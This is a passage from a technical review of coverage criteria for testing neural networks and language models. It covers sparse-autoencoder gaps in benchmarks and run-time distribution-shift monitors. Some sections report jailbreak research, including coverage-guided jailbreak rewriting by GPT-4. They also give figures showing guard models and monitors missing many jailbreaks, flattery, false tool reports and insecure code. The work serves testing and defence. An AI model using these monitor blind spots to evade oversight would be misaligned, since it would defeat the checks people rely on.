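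These numbers don't fully support their conclusion that higher coverage leads to fewer defects detected. Most of the negative correlations are weak, and only one is below −0.7. One of the photograph classifiers, ResNet56, had five positive correlations between 0.52 and 0.59. The main problem is that the correlations are unstable. For one digit classifier with ten hidden layers, under a single attack, the correlation was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2.

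Some of the negative results probably also come from the method. Raising λ shifts the attack away from its original aim, and the average share of successful attacks fell from 65 per cent at λ = 0 to 35 per cent at λ = 100,000. Almost any second aim would make an attack less successful. So the experiment is good evidence against adding coverage to an attack, but weaker evidence about suites that reach high coverage without being optimised for it. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, but do not call it useless.

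Raising coverage also had side effects. In 44 of the 64 results, the images in higher-coverage suites were less natural. In 21, the model's answers were spread less evenly over the classes. Some classes produce high coverage by default, so a program trying to raise coverage pushes images towards those classes.

### Ordinary errors and a rival measure

A developer whose classifier will never face an attacker cares less about adversarial examples than about ordinary photographs that it gets wrong. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) used errors of this ordinary kind in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They also tried to count defects instead of single errors, by grouping similar misclassified images into clusters and treating each cluster as one fault.

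To check whether the errors in a cluster share a cause, the researchers took each of the ten largest clusters in turn and retrained two models on 85 per cent of its images. Accuracy on the cluster's remaining images rose from zero to an average of 67 and 69 per cent for the two models, but accuracy on the other clusters rose to only 28 and 30 per cent. The clusters are not perfectly separate, but counting them still gives a better estimate of the number of defects than counting errors, because fifty near-identical mistakes no longer count as fifty defects.

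The rival measure in this study is geometric diversity, which scores how varied a set of inputs is without running the model under test. A separate image classifier, VGG-16, turns each image into a list of features. If V is the table with one row of features per image, then

G = det(V × Vᵀ)

which is the square of the volume that the rows span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), G is 1. For two similar images with features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), it is only 0.01.

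Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000, for each of six pairings of a model with a data set, giving 30 configurations for each measure. In the 20 configurations that involve a 12-layer network or one of three versions of LeNet, the correlation between geometric diversity and the number of faults was between 0.25 and 0.39. Neuron coverage had a statistically significant correlation with the number of faults in 2 of the same 20, when chance alone would produce about one. Boundary coverage on LeNet-1 had a significant correlation of −0.30 for sets of 100 images and 0.32 for sets of 200, which is hard to explain except as noise.

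Diversity clearly beat coverage here, but a correlation of 0.3 is still weak. Its square is 0.09, so diversity accounts for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in how the sets rank by number of faults. VGG-16's features are themselves activations, so this was also not quite a comparison of inputs with activations. Another network's activations, measured together as a volume, did better than the tested model's own activations, counted neuron by neuron. The volume is calculated from a determinant, which Kim, Humbatova and colleagues later recommended in place of NLC's sum.

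### The evidence for NLC

Yuan and colleagues made the strongest recent case for a coverage criterion, and much of it rests on ranking test suites. They reasoned that values from different criteria can't be compared, but that any good criterion should put certain suites in the right order. For diversity, they made noisy copies of 100 test images until they had 10,000, the size of the full test set, and made a second noisy suite ten times as large. The full set should score highest and the smaller noisy suite lowest. For faults, suites of successful adversarial examples should score above the ordinary test images, which should score above 1,000 images that an attack had altered without changing the model's answers. NLC was the only criterion that passed this last test.

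Kim and colleagues object that these rankings depend on the assumption in dispute. A varied suite may still have low coverage if it consists mostly of strange cases and leaves out normal ones. A suite of only adversarial examples may find many errors while exercising little of the model's everyday behaviour, just as a single test that exposes a bug usually runs less code than a full suite of passing tests.

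They also looked for counterexamples. On CIFAR-10, they made 101 mutants, which are versions of a model with a typical developer's mistake deliberately built in, and counted how many each suite exposed. The ordinary test images exposed 44, and images altered without changing the model's answers exposed 46. The difference is small, but it contradicts the ranking, which rates the altered images as the weaker suite. This is probably because the alterations move an image closer to the point where the model's answer would flip, where a small defect is more likely to show.

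Their counterexample on diversity is less convincing. They compared the average activations of noisy suites with those of the full test set. A suite of noisy copies of 100 random images came very close to the full set, while one made from 100 images of a single cluster differed almost 200 times as much. So noisy copies of a few well-spread images can produce nearly the same average activations as the full set. But a suite can match the average while missing all the rare images, which are often the ones a tester most wants.

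Even so, the main objection seems right. If people disagree about whether coverage tracks diversity or faults, an evaluation cannot assume the answer. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring performance on real or planted faults with nested suites, where each suite contains all the tests of the one before and is therefore at least as strong. They call Yuan and colleagues' other main experiment properly designed. It compared NLC with earlier criteria as a guide for a program that mutates inputs.

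### Language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image models, most of them small. Ren and colleagues ran what they believe is the first study of these criteria on transformers. They tested neuron, k-multisection, boundary and strong-activation coverage, both versions of NLC, and a newer criterion called causality-aware coverage, which counts the connections between neurons where the tests reveal a causal effect. Counting each threshold and number of sections separately, they tested 11 settings. The models range from ALBERT, with 12 million parameters, to Llama 2, with 7 billion, and most of the detailed results are for BERT, T5 and Llama 2. The six tasks are translation, summarisation and four kinds of classification (news topics, film reviews, matching questions, and whether one sentence follows from another).

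Their first experiment includes the control that *DeepGauge* lacked. They began with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. To these they added either 5,000 altered texts that the model got wrong or 5,000 altered texts that it still got right. In decoder-only models, the type that includes Llama 2, the erroneous texts raised boundary coverage by 22.1 percentage points and the harmless ones by 21.6. Over all the settings, the advantage of the erroneous texts averaged 0.32 points by the paper's headline figure. (The text also gives 0.28, and the averages it tabulates for each type of model work out at 0.23.)

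The advantage is small but probably real. It was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons where coverage could still change. In decoder-only models, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose by 4.1 points with the erroneous texts, compared with 1.9 with the harmless ones. But nearly all the new states that appeared with errors also appeared with harmless changes. The attacks also choose which words to alter, so the erroneous texts may have been stranger to begin with. If so, the 0.32 points overstate the effect of the errors.

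In the second experiment, on diversity, Ren and colleagues used a design from Yuan and colleagues. They expanded a small sample of texts with slight variations to make two suites, one as large as the original and one larger. They expected the original suite to have the highest coverage and the smaller expanded one the lowest. This held in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. (The paper gives the total as 44 out of 56, but its tables contain 55 cases.) NLC and its variant account for six of the eleven failures. The objection to assumed rankings also applies here, although 5,000 separate texts are surely more varied than slight rewordings of a few.

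The third experiment relies on a weaker assumption. The researchers took 2,500 texts from one class and added 2,500 more, either from the same class or from a different one. The two larger suites are the same size, so size cannot explain a difference in coverage between them. On BERT, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was 59.0 per cent for the first 2,500 texts, 67.5 per cent after adding more of the same class, and 83.0 per cent after adding a second class instead. Coverage followed this expected order in 30 of 33 cases. Two of the exceptions were on BERT at low thresholds, where coverage was already close to 100 per cent, and the third was with the version of NLC that depends on the order of the tests.

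The last experiment is the coverage-guided search whose running times were given earlier. It started from 1,000 texts and made 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Whenever a new text raised coverage without causing an error, the program kept it to change further. For translation and summarisation, the researchers measured the fall in BLEU, a score of how closely the model's output matches a reference text.

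| Guidance | Errors in 10,000 new texts (classification) | Fall in BLEU (translation and summarisation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | 7.11% |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 7.56% |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 7.94% |
| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 | 7.61% |
| All three | 2,045 | 10.65% |

The best result was 456 more errors than with no guidance, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. That is 29 per cent more errors from the same number of texts, which a tester might find useful, though Ren and colleagues call the improvement slight. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35 per cent, which does not match any figure in its results. Neuron coverage alone found 15 more errors than with no guidance, a difference well within the range of chance.

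It is less clear that coverage produced the gain. The guided program keeps texts that raise coverage and changes them again, while the unguided version, as the paper describes it, made its changes to the original texts. Texts changed several times are more likely to confuse a model, and more likely to have lost their meaning. A better control would keep texts at random, at the same rate as the guided program, change them again, and count the errors found.

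### Why the studies disagree

Some of the positive findings probably arise because altering an input tends to produce both new activations and errors. Suites with more altered inputs will then have higher coverage and more errors, even if the new activations have nothing to do with the errors. This would explain why, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out, coverage in earlier work correlated with errors when the suites included adversarial examples but not when they contained only natural inputs.

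A test suite's size can mislead in the same way, since a larger suite reaches more states and finds more faults. Harel-Canada et al. and Aghababaeyan et al. compared suites of equal size and found a much weaker relation between coverage and fault detection than the early work had suggested.

Ren and colleagues found that coverage usually increases with the diversity of a test suite, while Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no correlation. But the first group compared very different suites, such as inputs from one class against inputs from two, while the second compared random samples of the same data, which are all about equally diverse. Coverage may reflect only large differences in diversity. That could also partly explain why coverage did poorly with natural errors, but not fully, because geometric diversity did pick up a signal in the same samples.

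It also matters whether people only measure coverage or try to raise it. Among suites of real texts, higher coverage went with a better balance of classes. When a program altered images to increase coverage, the balance of the model's answers often got worse. The models and tasks differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but this is what one would expect of an indirect measure, because coverage can be raised in many ways and finding a better variety of realistic inputs is rarely the easiest.

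It is uncertain how far these findings apply to today's largest models. On diversity, Ren and colleagues found similar success rates for BERT, T5 and Llama 2, although Llama 2 has about 60 times as many parameters as BERT. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and none of these studies tested a larger model or one that carries out long tasks by itself.

### The older dispute over code coverage

Software engineers had already had a similar debate about code coverage. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and counted how many planted bugs each suite caught. Suites that covered more code caught more bugs, but largely because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was low to moderate. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding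 under-tested parts of a program but is a poor target.

Whatever the correlations are, programmers still have a good reason to look at code coverage. If a coverage report shows that no tests have run the code for handling a failed payment, they know what to test next.

Neuron coverage gives much less help of this kind. An uncovered neuron does not usually correspond to anything a tester could try. Most errors in Ren and colleagues' experiment occurred with states that harmless texts also reach, so a test suite could cover those states without containing any errors.

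As Aghababaeyan and colleagues explain, testers who rely on coverage in ordinary software assume that inputs which run the same code will mostly succeed or fail together, so one test can stand in for many. This assumption often fails for neural networks, because two inputs that look almost identical can get different answers. A correct answer for one input is therefore weak evidence that the model will correctly handle the next input that reaches the same state, and even 100 per cent coverage would not show that the testing was sufficient.

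Coverage seems to measure how differently the model processes the inputs in a suite, at least when the differences are large. A suite with unusually low coverage for its size may have left out a whole class of inputs, and Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to pick a balanced sample when there is money to label only a few texts. But coverage hardly distinguishes a harmless misspelling like "Htow" from one like "medicwne" that changes the model's answer, and a suite can contain many of the first kind and none of the second.

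## Measuring coverage by concepts instead of neurons

Knowing that a neuron is uncovered rarely helps testers decide what test to write. Several groups have therefore tried to measure coverage using units that correspond to concepts, such as refusing a request, instead of neurons, and to list the concepts a set of tests doesn't cover.

### One neuron, many concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that a language model's neurons tend to encode many concepts at once, and that each concept usually involves many neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and that text about medicines gives the activations (3, 1), text about football (1, 3) and text about law (2, 2). Both neurons exceed a threshold of 0.5 every time, so a single text about medicines gives 100 per cent neuron coverage. That figure does not show that football and law are untested.

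A sparse autoencoder can give each of the three concepts its own feature, and training it to keep few features active encourages this. The pattern (2, 2) could be described as equal parts medicines and football, but that takes two active features, while a "law" feature describes it with one. Peng and colleagues write that a whole collection of text may span a great many concepts, while any one sentence contains only a few. The text about medicines covers one of the three features.

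A feature is a number that anyone can measure, and researchers usually have another language model label it with a guess about what makes that number rise. Several of the problems below come from treating the label and the feature as the same thing.

### Neuron counts on jailbreak prompts

An early attempt to apply coverage to language model safety still used neurons. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 paraphrases of those questions, 500 plainly harmful requests, or 500 harmful requests rewritten as jailbreaks. They measured five coverage criteria on four models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters.

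In the attention layers of Llama 2, neuron coverage rose by 3 per cent with the paraphrases, 10 per cent with the plain harmful requests and 19 per cent with the jailbreaks. The plain harmful requests, which the model tends to refuse, as it should, therefore produced about half as large an increase as the jailbreaks. They differ from the ordinary questions in topic, and the jailbreaks differ in wording as well.

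A useful control would be 500 harmless prompts of an unfamiliar kind. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in reverse, adding harmless prompts to suites of harmful ones. Average coverage across five neuron-level criteria rose by 22 per cent on one collection and 43 per cent on another, in both cases more than when they added successful jailbreaks. Adding whichever kind of prompt is new to the suite seems to raise neuron coverage, much as Ren and colleagues found with harmless alterations.

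Zhou and colleagues also trained a small classifier to detect jailbreaks from the number of active neurons in each attention layer, which gives 32 numbers per prompt for Llama 2. Its accuracy averaged 93.61 per cent across three models and six sets of prompts. On Llama 2 it reached 94 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the best alternative they tried. But the classifier is a probe trained on 2,500 labelled attacks, so its success is little evidence that novelty would reveal an attack without labels.

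It is also unclear whether the classifier learned to recognise anything beyond the jailbreak templates. Two of the six sets contain harmless questions and four contain attacks. None contains harmful requests without a jailbreak template, or harmless requests with one, so a classifier that recognised only the templates could do well. It was most accurate on a model with no safety training, which has no trained refusals for a jailbreak to bypass. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates may explain the higher coverage in such models.

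Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show how easily this can happen. They trained probes on language models' activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, with over 98 per cent accuracy on familiar data. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95 per cent. They then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified between 63 and 92 per cent of these harmless prompts as harmful. When they reworded the same harmless prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 per cent. The result doesn't carry over directly to neuron counts, because the probes used full activations, but Zhou and colleagues' test sets cannot rule out the same explanation.

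One result from the jailbreak study bears more directly on behaviour. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite jailbreaks over five rounds, starting each new round from either the prompts that most raised coverage or prompts chosen at random. Successful jailbreaks rose from 6 in the first round to 32 in the fifth with coverage, and from 2 to 12 with random selection. The difference is large, but the first-round gap arose before coverage had selected any prompts, so some of the difference is probably luck.

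Wei and colleagues address this by measuring only the activity that matters for safety. They take 100 harmful prompts, find the 64 directions along which the model's activations vary most, and count how many of these a test suite reaches. With this measure, adding harmless prompts raised their combined score by less than 1 per cent on the first of the two collections. The increase is small partly because the directions come from harmful prompts. The method also requires testers to decide beforehand which subject they care about.

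### Concepts missing from benchmarks

A sparse autoencoder needs no such decision. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use one to examine benchmarks, the standard sets of scored questions on which developers compare models. For each feature c and question i, they calculate an activation score:

s(c, i) = (sum of c's activations over all tokens in i) / (number of tokens in i)

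The coverage of feature c in benchmark b compares its total score with that of the average feature:

coverage(b, c) = Σᵢ s(c, i) / (average of Σᵢ s(c′, i) over all features c′)

Suppose an autoencoder has four features, whose scores over a benchmark add up to 5 for arithmetic, 2 for medicines, 1 for law and 0 for refusals. Dividing each total by the average, 2, gives coverage of 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. For a suite of benchmarks, Bohacek and colleagues average each feature's coverage across the benchmarks. They call a feature missing if the result is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. The lowest tenth of the remaining features count as underrepresented and the highest tenth as overrepresented.

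Under these rules, a feature can be "missing" even if a few tokens activate it faintly, and every suite has underrepresented features by definition. The score also lacks a reference set, so a feature for a rare subject will have low coverage even in a benchmark that reflects ordinary use perfectly.

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, using an autoencoder with about 65,000 features and ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths, reasoning and social bias. Together, the benchmarks missed 314 features, under 1 per cent of the total. The labels of these features include "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Individually, nine of the ten benchmarks missed at least 30 per cent of all features, but most features are irrelevant to most benchmarks. Another language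 model judged between 5 and 35 per cent of the features to be relevant, depending on the benchmark.

Many of the gaps concern how an assistant behaves, and the method may exaggerate them. The score for these ten benchmarks uses the text of the question but not the model's reply, so features for what the assistant does when replying are less likely to be active. A separate analysis of chatbot conversations included replies, and a feature for rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the least covered.

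The most convincing gaps are those that people confirmed by checking the tests. In SWE-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, features for compilation and computer security had very low coverage, and none of the twelve software projects it draws on is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, some pairs of features almost never occurred together, such as "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict". A keyword search and manual review confirmed that MMLU has no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another such pair led the researchers to find that it also has none about the Arab Spring.

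### Checking the gaps against performance

The same activation scores can show where a model does badly. If m(i) is the model's mark on question i, from 0 to 1, then its performance on feature c is a weighted average:

performance(b, c) = Σᵢ m(i) × s(c, i) / Σᵢ s(c, i)

If a feature scores 3 on a question the model gets right and 1 on a question it gets wrong, performance is 3/4. Llama 3.1's lowest-performing features included those for politely declining requests, durations and dates, and the addition sign. Bohacek and colleagues warn that low performance may only mean that the feature tends to occur in hard questions.

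Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, performed poorly on a "Foreign languages, names" feature. To test this weakness, they wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times with the people unnamed and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right 80 per cent of the time without names and 30 per cent with them. This suggests that the names lowered its accuracy, but if they made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7 per cent of the time. They also didn't test English names, so any names might have lowered its accuracy.

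They also checked whether the scores were stable. Randomly dropping a fifth of the questions changed the scores very little. Removing the 100 questions most associated with the best-performing features lowered the median performance by 0.6 per cent, and removing those most associated with the worst-performing features raised it by 1.3 per cent. This second check is weak, because removing questions that a model tends to get right will normally lower its average.

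None of this tests whether the model fails on the missing concepts. Performance on a feature is undefined if no question activates it, so the list of weaknesses can only contain concepts that the benchmarks test. To find out how the model performs on the missing concepts, somebody has to write new questions about them and run the model.

### Filling the gaps with synthetic data

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, did write new examples for missing features, although they used them for training and not for testing. Their method starts with a reference set, a large body of text relevant to a task. A feature counts as active in a text if its highest activation on any token exceeds a threshold, which avoids diluting a brief activation by averaging. A language model then judges which features bear on the task. For detecting toxic requests, it kept a feature for questions about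 robbery and rejected one that responds to the word "According". The missing-feature set is

F_miss = (relevant features active in the reference set) − (relevant features active in the training data)

and coverage is the number of relevant features active in the training data divided by the number active in the reference set. If the reference set activates features for robbery, threats, hacking and cheating in exams, and the training data activates only those for robbery and threats, coverage is 50 per cent and the other two features are missing. (Subtracting the other way round, to find features that a trusted set never activated, gives a kind of novelty score.)

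For each missing feature, a language model writes some texts from the feature's description. The researchers pick one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, and show the model both as examples for writing new texts. They keep only the new texts that pass the threshold and train on those.

| Task and measure | Before | Best rival synthetic data | Filling missing features |
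|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests (area under the precision-recall curve) | 39.0% | 58.8% | 62.6% |
| Predicting which answer people prefer (accuracy) | 62.9% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Following instructions (win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length) | 1.8% | 11.3% | 20.3% |

On toxicity, the correlation between feature coverage and performance was 0.95, while variety in words, grammar or general meaning correlated only weakly with improvement. Li and colleagues also covered 30, 60, 90 or 100 per cent of the missing features, using 200 new texts each time. Performance rose at each step, so the gain did not come just from having more data. Many early studies of neuron coverage lacked this kind of control.

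This result is good evidence that some missing features mark real gaps in what a model has learned. But the features had already been filtered for relevance to the task, so the result doesn't support worrying about a feature just because it is absent. A gap in a test suite also differs from a gap in training data, since the model may have learned the untested subject well. Li and colleagues add that preliminary results on maths and programming suggest features from a single layer may be inadequate for complex reasoning.

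### From an untested concept to an untested behaviour

A feature on the missing list may not mean that the benchmarks lack the concept. When Bohacek and colleagues ran the same ten benchmarks through a version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the missing features included one labelled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", even though two of the benchmarks consist entirely of maths problems. Either the label is wrong or the feature stays inactive on much of the text that fits it.

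Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to activate on text similar to their usual examples. They had a language model write new passages resembling those that activate a feature, and counted how many also activated it. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with a clear meaning, 82 activated on half of the passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor passages are not the main cause, because human judges rated 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the real examples. The study left out features too rare to supply 15 examples, which are the kind one would expect to find on a list of gaps.

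One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" stays inactive because a more specific one such as "algebra" is active instead. "Math" might then appear on the list of missing concepts for a benchmark full of algebra. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as autoencoders get wider, so using a wider one to get finer concepts doesn't help. The opposite error, leaving a missing concept off the list, is harder to notice. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a concept can never appear on the list if the autoencoder has no feature for it.

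A test suite that covers every individual concept can still leave combinations of concepts untested. MMLU's missing question about Cuba is an example, since the benchmark can mention Cuba in one question and invasions in another without combining them. An autoencoder with 65,000 features has about 2.1 billion pairs, most of them meaningless. Wei and colleagues count pairs among only 64 directions, which gives a manageable 2,016. On one of their three models, however, the starting suite had already reached nearly every pair, so new tests could hardly raise the count.

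Wei and colleagues also group harmful prompts into clusters, each representing a typical mixture of concepts, and count how many clusters a test suite reaches. On one collection of prompts, adding jailbreaks raised this count by 27 per cent, while adding the same number of direct requests raised it by 13 per cent. They take this as a sign that jailbreaks exploit unusual combinations of concepts. On the other collection the figures were 7 and 6 per cent, so the effect may depend heavily on the prompts.

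A concept can also appear in a test that checks something else. A maths question about a pharmacist dividing tablets between bottles may activate a "medicines" feature, but it tests division, not whether the model would give a dangerous dose to someone who asked for one. A multiple-choice question about polite refusals can activate the refusal feature without giving the model anything to refuse. This seems to me the most serious limit, because what a test checks depends on how people score the answer, and better autoencoders would not change that.

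### The case for an incomplete list

In one set of 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations. Results like this led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. But in those tasks the researcher names the concept beforehand. Peng and colleagues defend the method by arguing that it is most useful when nobody knows what to look for, because it produces a list of candidate concepts.

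Finding gaps in a test suite is a job of that kind. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative to activations, a search tool that retrieves benchmark questions relevant to a described use. A tester can use it to discover that a "poetry" benchmark contains no haikus, but only if they think to search for haikus. In the MMLU case, a keyword search was enough to confirm the gap once the features had suggested what to search for.

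The features need not come from the model under test, either. Bohacek and colleagues found broadly similar themes when they analysed Llama 3.1 with the activations and autoencoder of a smaller model, Gemma 2. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2 improved more with training data based on Llama's features than with data based on its own. These results suggest that the features are mainly a detailed catalogue of what text can be about. Such a catalogue is enough for finding forgotten topics, but the results weaken the claim that it reveals something particular about one model's inner workings.

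The defenders' argument is sound if testers use the list for suggestions. Testers might spend a few minutes looking at the benchmark because of a false entry, but a true one can lead to a question nobody had thought to ask. Missing entries do harm only if someone takes a short list to mean that testing is nearly finished.

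## Detecting distribution shift while a model is in use

Even after thorough testing, people will eventually give a model inputs that nobody thought to try. A run-time monitor is a program that records the model's activations on every input while the model is in use and raises an alarm when they lie too far from those of the reference set. The operator can then withhold the model's answer, ask a person to check it or collect more training data. Most studies of these monitors test whether they detect distribution shift, such as a photograph of something the model never learned to classify. Results are weaker for detecting wrong answers, which is a separate task.

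### Stored patterns and boxes

Cheng and colleagues tested their 2018 monitor on wrong answers. It stores the on/off patterns of correctly classified training images and accepts a new pattern if it differs from a stored one in at most γ places. They ran it on a classifier of handwritten digits that got 1.19 per cent of the validation images wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

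| Tolerance γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Errors that the monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

Flagging images at random would find an error 1.19 per cent of the time, so unfamiliar patterns carry some information about errors. A higher tolerance makes each alarm more likely to be correct, but the monitor then misses most of the errors. The monitor did better on stop signs, where more than half of the images it flagged at γ = 3 were errors. That result is fragile because the published percentages fit a sample of 240 images, of which the monitor flagged 11 and was right about 6.

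Storing whole patterns also takes a lot of memory. Henzinger and colleagues tried the method on a layer of 84 neurons and ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes. Their boxes need only two numbers per neuron, the lowest and highest activation in training. One box per class would contain a lot of empty space, so they first cluster each class's patterns and draw a box around each cluster.

To test the boxes, the researchers trained networks on some of the classes in a data set and treated images from the other classes as novel. A box never flags an input that was used to draw it, so a false alarm means that the reference set was too small. When the researchers redrew the boxes to include the ordinary test images, the false alarms on those images necessarily disappeared, but the monitor still detected nearly as many of the novel images. On traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class,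 the boxes were too small, so the researchers widened them by 10 per cent. Widening the boxes also makes the monitor miss more novel inputs, because more of them fall inside.

A box limits each neuron separately, so it doesn't capture how neurons vary together. Henzinger and colleagues tried a tighter shape, the "octagon", which also limits the sum and difference of every pair of neurons. The octagon took 121 seconds, compared with 2 for boxes, and boxes on four layers detected more novel images than the octagon, with fewer false alarms.

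### Coverage as a monitor

A value can fall inside the box even if the training data rarely produced anything similar. For example, a neuron might have reached 10 once in training and otherwise stayed below 1, yet a value of 6 would still be inside the box. To address this, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, adapt the coverage measure that testers use to check which states a test suite has reached. They measure how thoroughly the training data covered the state that a new input produces.

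They first multiply each neuron's output by a gradient that reflects how strongly the neuron affects the model's prediction, and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1. A histogram of the training data then gives the density κ(z) of each state z, and the neuron's score is

coverage(z) = min(κ(z), r) / r

where r is the density that counts as full coverage. If r is 2, a state with density 0.5 scores 0.25, and one with density 3 scores 1. The monitor averages these scores over a layer's neurons, adds up the layers, and flags inputs with a low total.

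Liu and colleagues compared this method with 21 others on standard image tests, and it had the best average on each. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, its AUROC was 0.93 when the shifted images were handwritten digits. When they were photographs of places, its AUROC was only 0.73, while simply measuring the distance to the nearest training examples gave 0.79. So the method with the best average can still be a poor choice for the shift that occurs. This method is also sensitive to its settings. On the ten-class CIFAR-10, making the squeezing function ten times steeper than its best setting lowered the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.55.

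### Mahalanobis distance

Boxes and the score from Liu and colleagues both check each neuron separately, so they can miss unusual combinations of activations. For example, two neurons might each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference set, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. In the activation patterns (2, 2) and (2, −2), each neuron is two standard deviations from its mean, which is only slightly unusual. Both patterns are also the same straight-line distance from the mean, about 2.8. But (2, −2) is very unusual, because the two neurons nearly always rise and fall together.

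The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. If μ is the list of mean activations and Σ the matrix of covariances, then the distance of a pattern x is

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

For these two neurons, this simplifies to

D² = (x₁² + x₂² − 1.8 × x₁ × x₂) / 0.19

where 1.8 is twice the correlation and 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². The pattern (2, 2) gives D² = (4 + 4 − 7.2) / 0.19 ≈ 4.2, and so a distance of about 2.1. The pattern (2, −2) gives D² = (4 + 4 + 7.2) / 0.19 = 80, a distance of about 8.9. A threshold of 4 would separate them easily.

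For a classifier, the usual method calculates a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then uses these to score an input by its distance to the nearest mean. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) explains why this works very well on some image models and badly on others. The method assumes that the activations for each class form a bell-shaped cloud, with the same shape for every class. In the models where it did badly, the overall size of the activations varied far more than this allows. Inputs with large activations got high scores and inputs with small activations got low ones, whether or not they were shifted. Plain black or single-colour images tend to produce small activations, so the method often accepted them as normal.

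Their remedy is to first divide each activation pattern by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), so that only its direction counts. They tried this on 44 image models, setting the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5 per cent of ordinary images. On average over five sets of shifted images, the share that the monitor missed fell from 42.5 to 34.9 per cent. It fell in 41 of the 44 models, and the exceptions included two whose activations already varied little in size.

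This one line of code is a real improvement, but the monitor still misses a third of the shifted images. The change also brings back an old blind spot, because the monitor can no longer tell the doubled input in the toy network from the original. Ignoring size was clearly worth it on these image tests, but it might not be on a task where an extreme size is the warning sign.

### Monitors for language models

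Several recent monitors still use the Mahalanobis distance but change the activations they apply it to. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) screens requests to a language model by averaging the activations over all tokens, and flags a request that is far from both the known safe requests and the known unsafe ones. For robot-control models, *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures a separate distance at each token position and takes the largest, so that averaging doesn't hide a single unusual token.

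*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how activations change from one layer to the next. Within each layer, it scales every coordinate by its standard deviation and ignores correlations between coordinates, so (2, 2) and (2, −2) would both score 2.8. This requires much less data and memory, because a layer with 4,096 coordinates has over eight million different covariances.

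Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test on language models so far in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained their own guard model, a language model that learns from labelled examples to recognise unsafe conversations. To make sure that some kinds of misbehaviour were new to it, they left seven kinds out of its training data, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and insecure code. They then added a Mahalanobis score to the guard's own score. In each case they set the threshold so that 1 per cent of ordinary safe conversations would trigger an alarm.

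| Conversations | Guard alone flags | Guard plus Mahalanobis flags |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, of a familiar kind | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| False reports about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of all seven unfamiliar kinds | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

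The guard's drop from 90.8 to 38.8 per cent shows why people want a novelty detector. Adding one recovers some of the loss and takes little compute. On a different family of models, the best combination of guard and detector built on a small model did at least as well as a guard about 20 times larger working alone.

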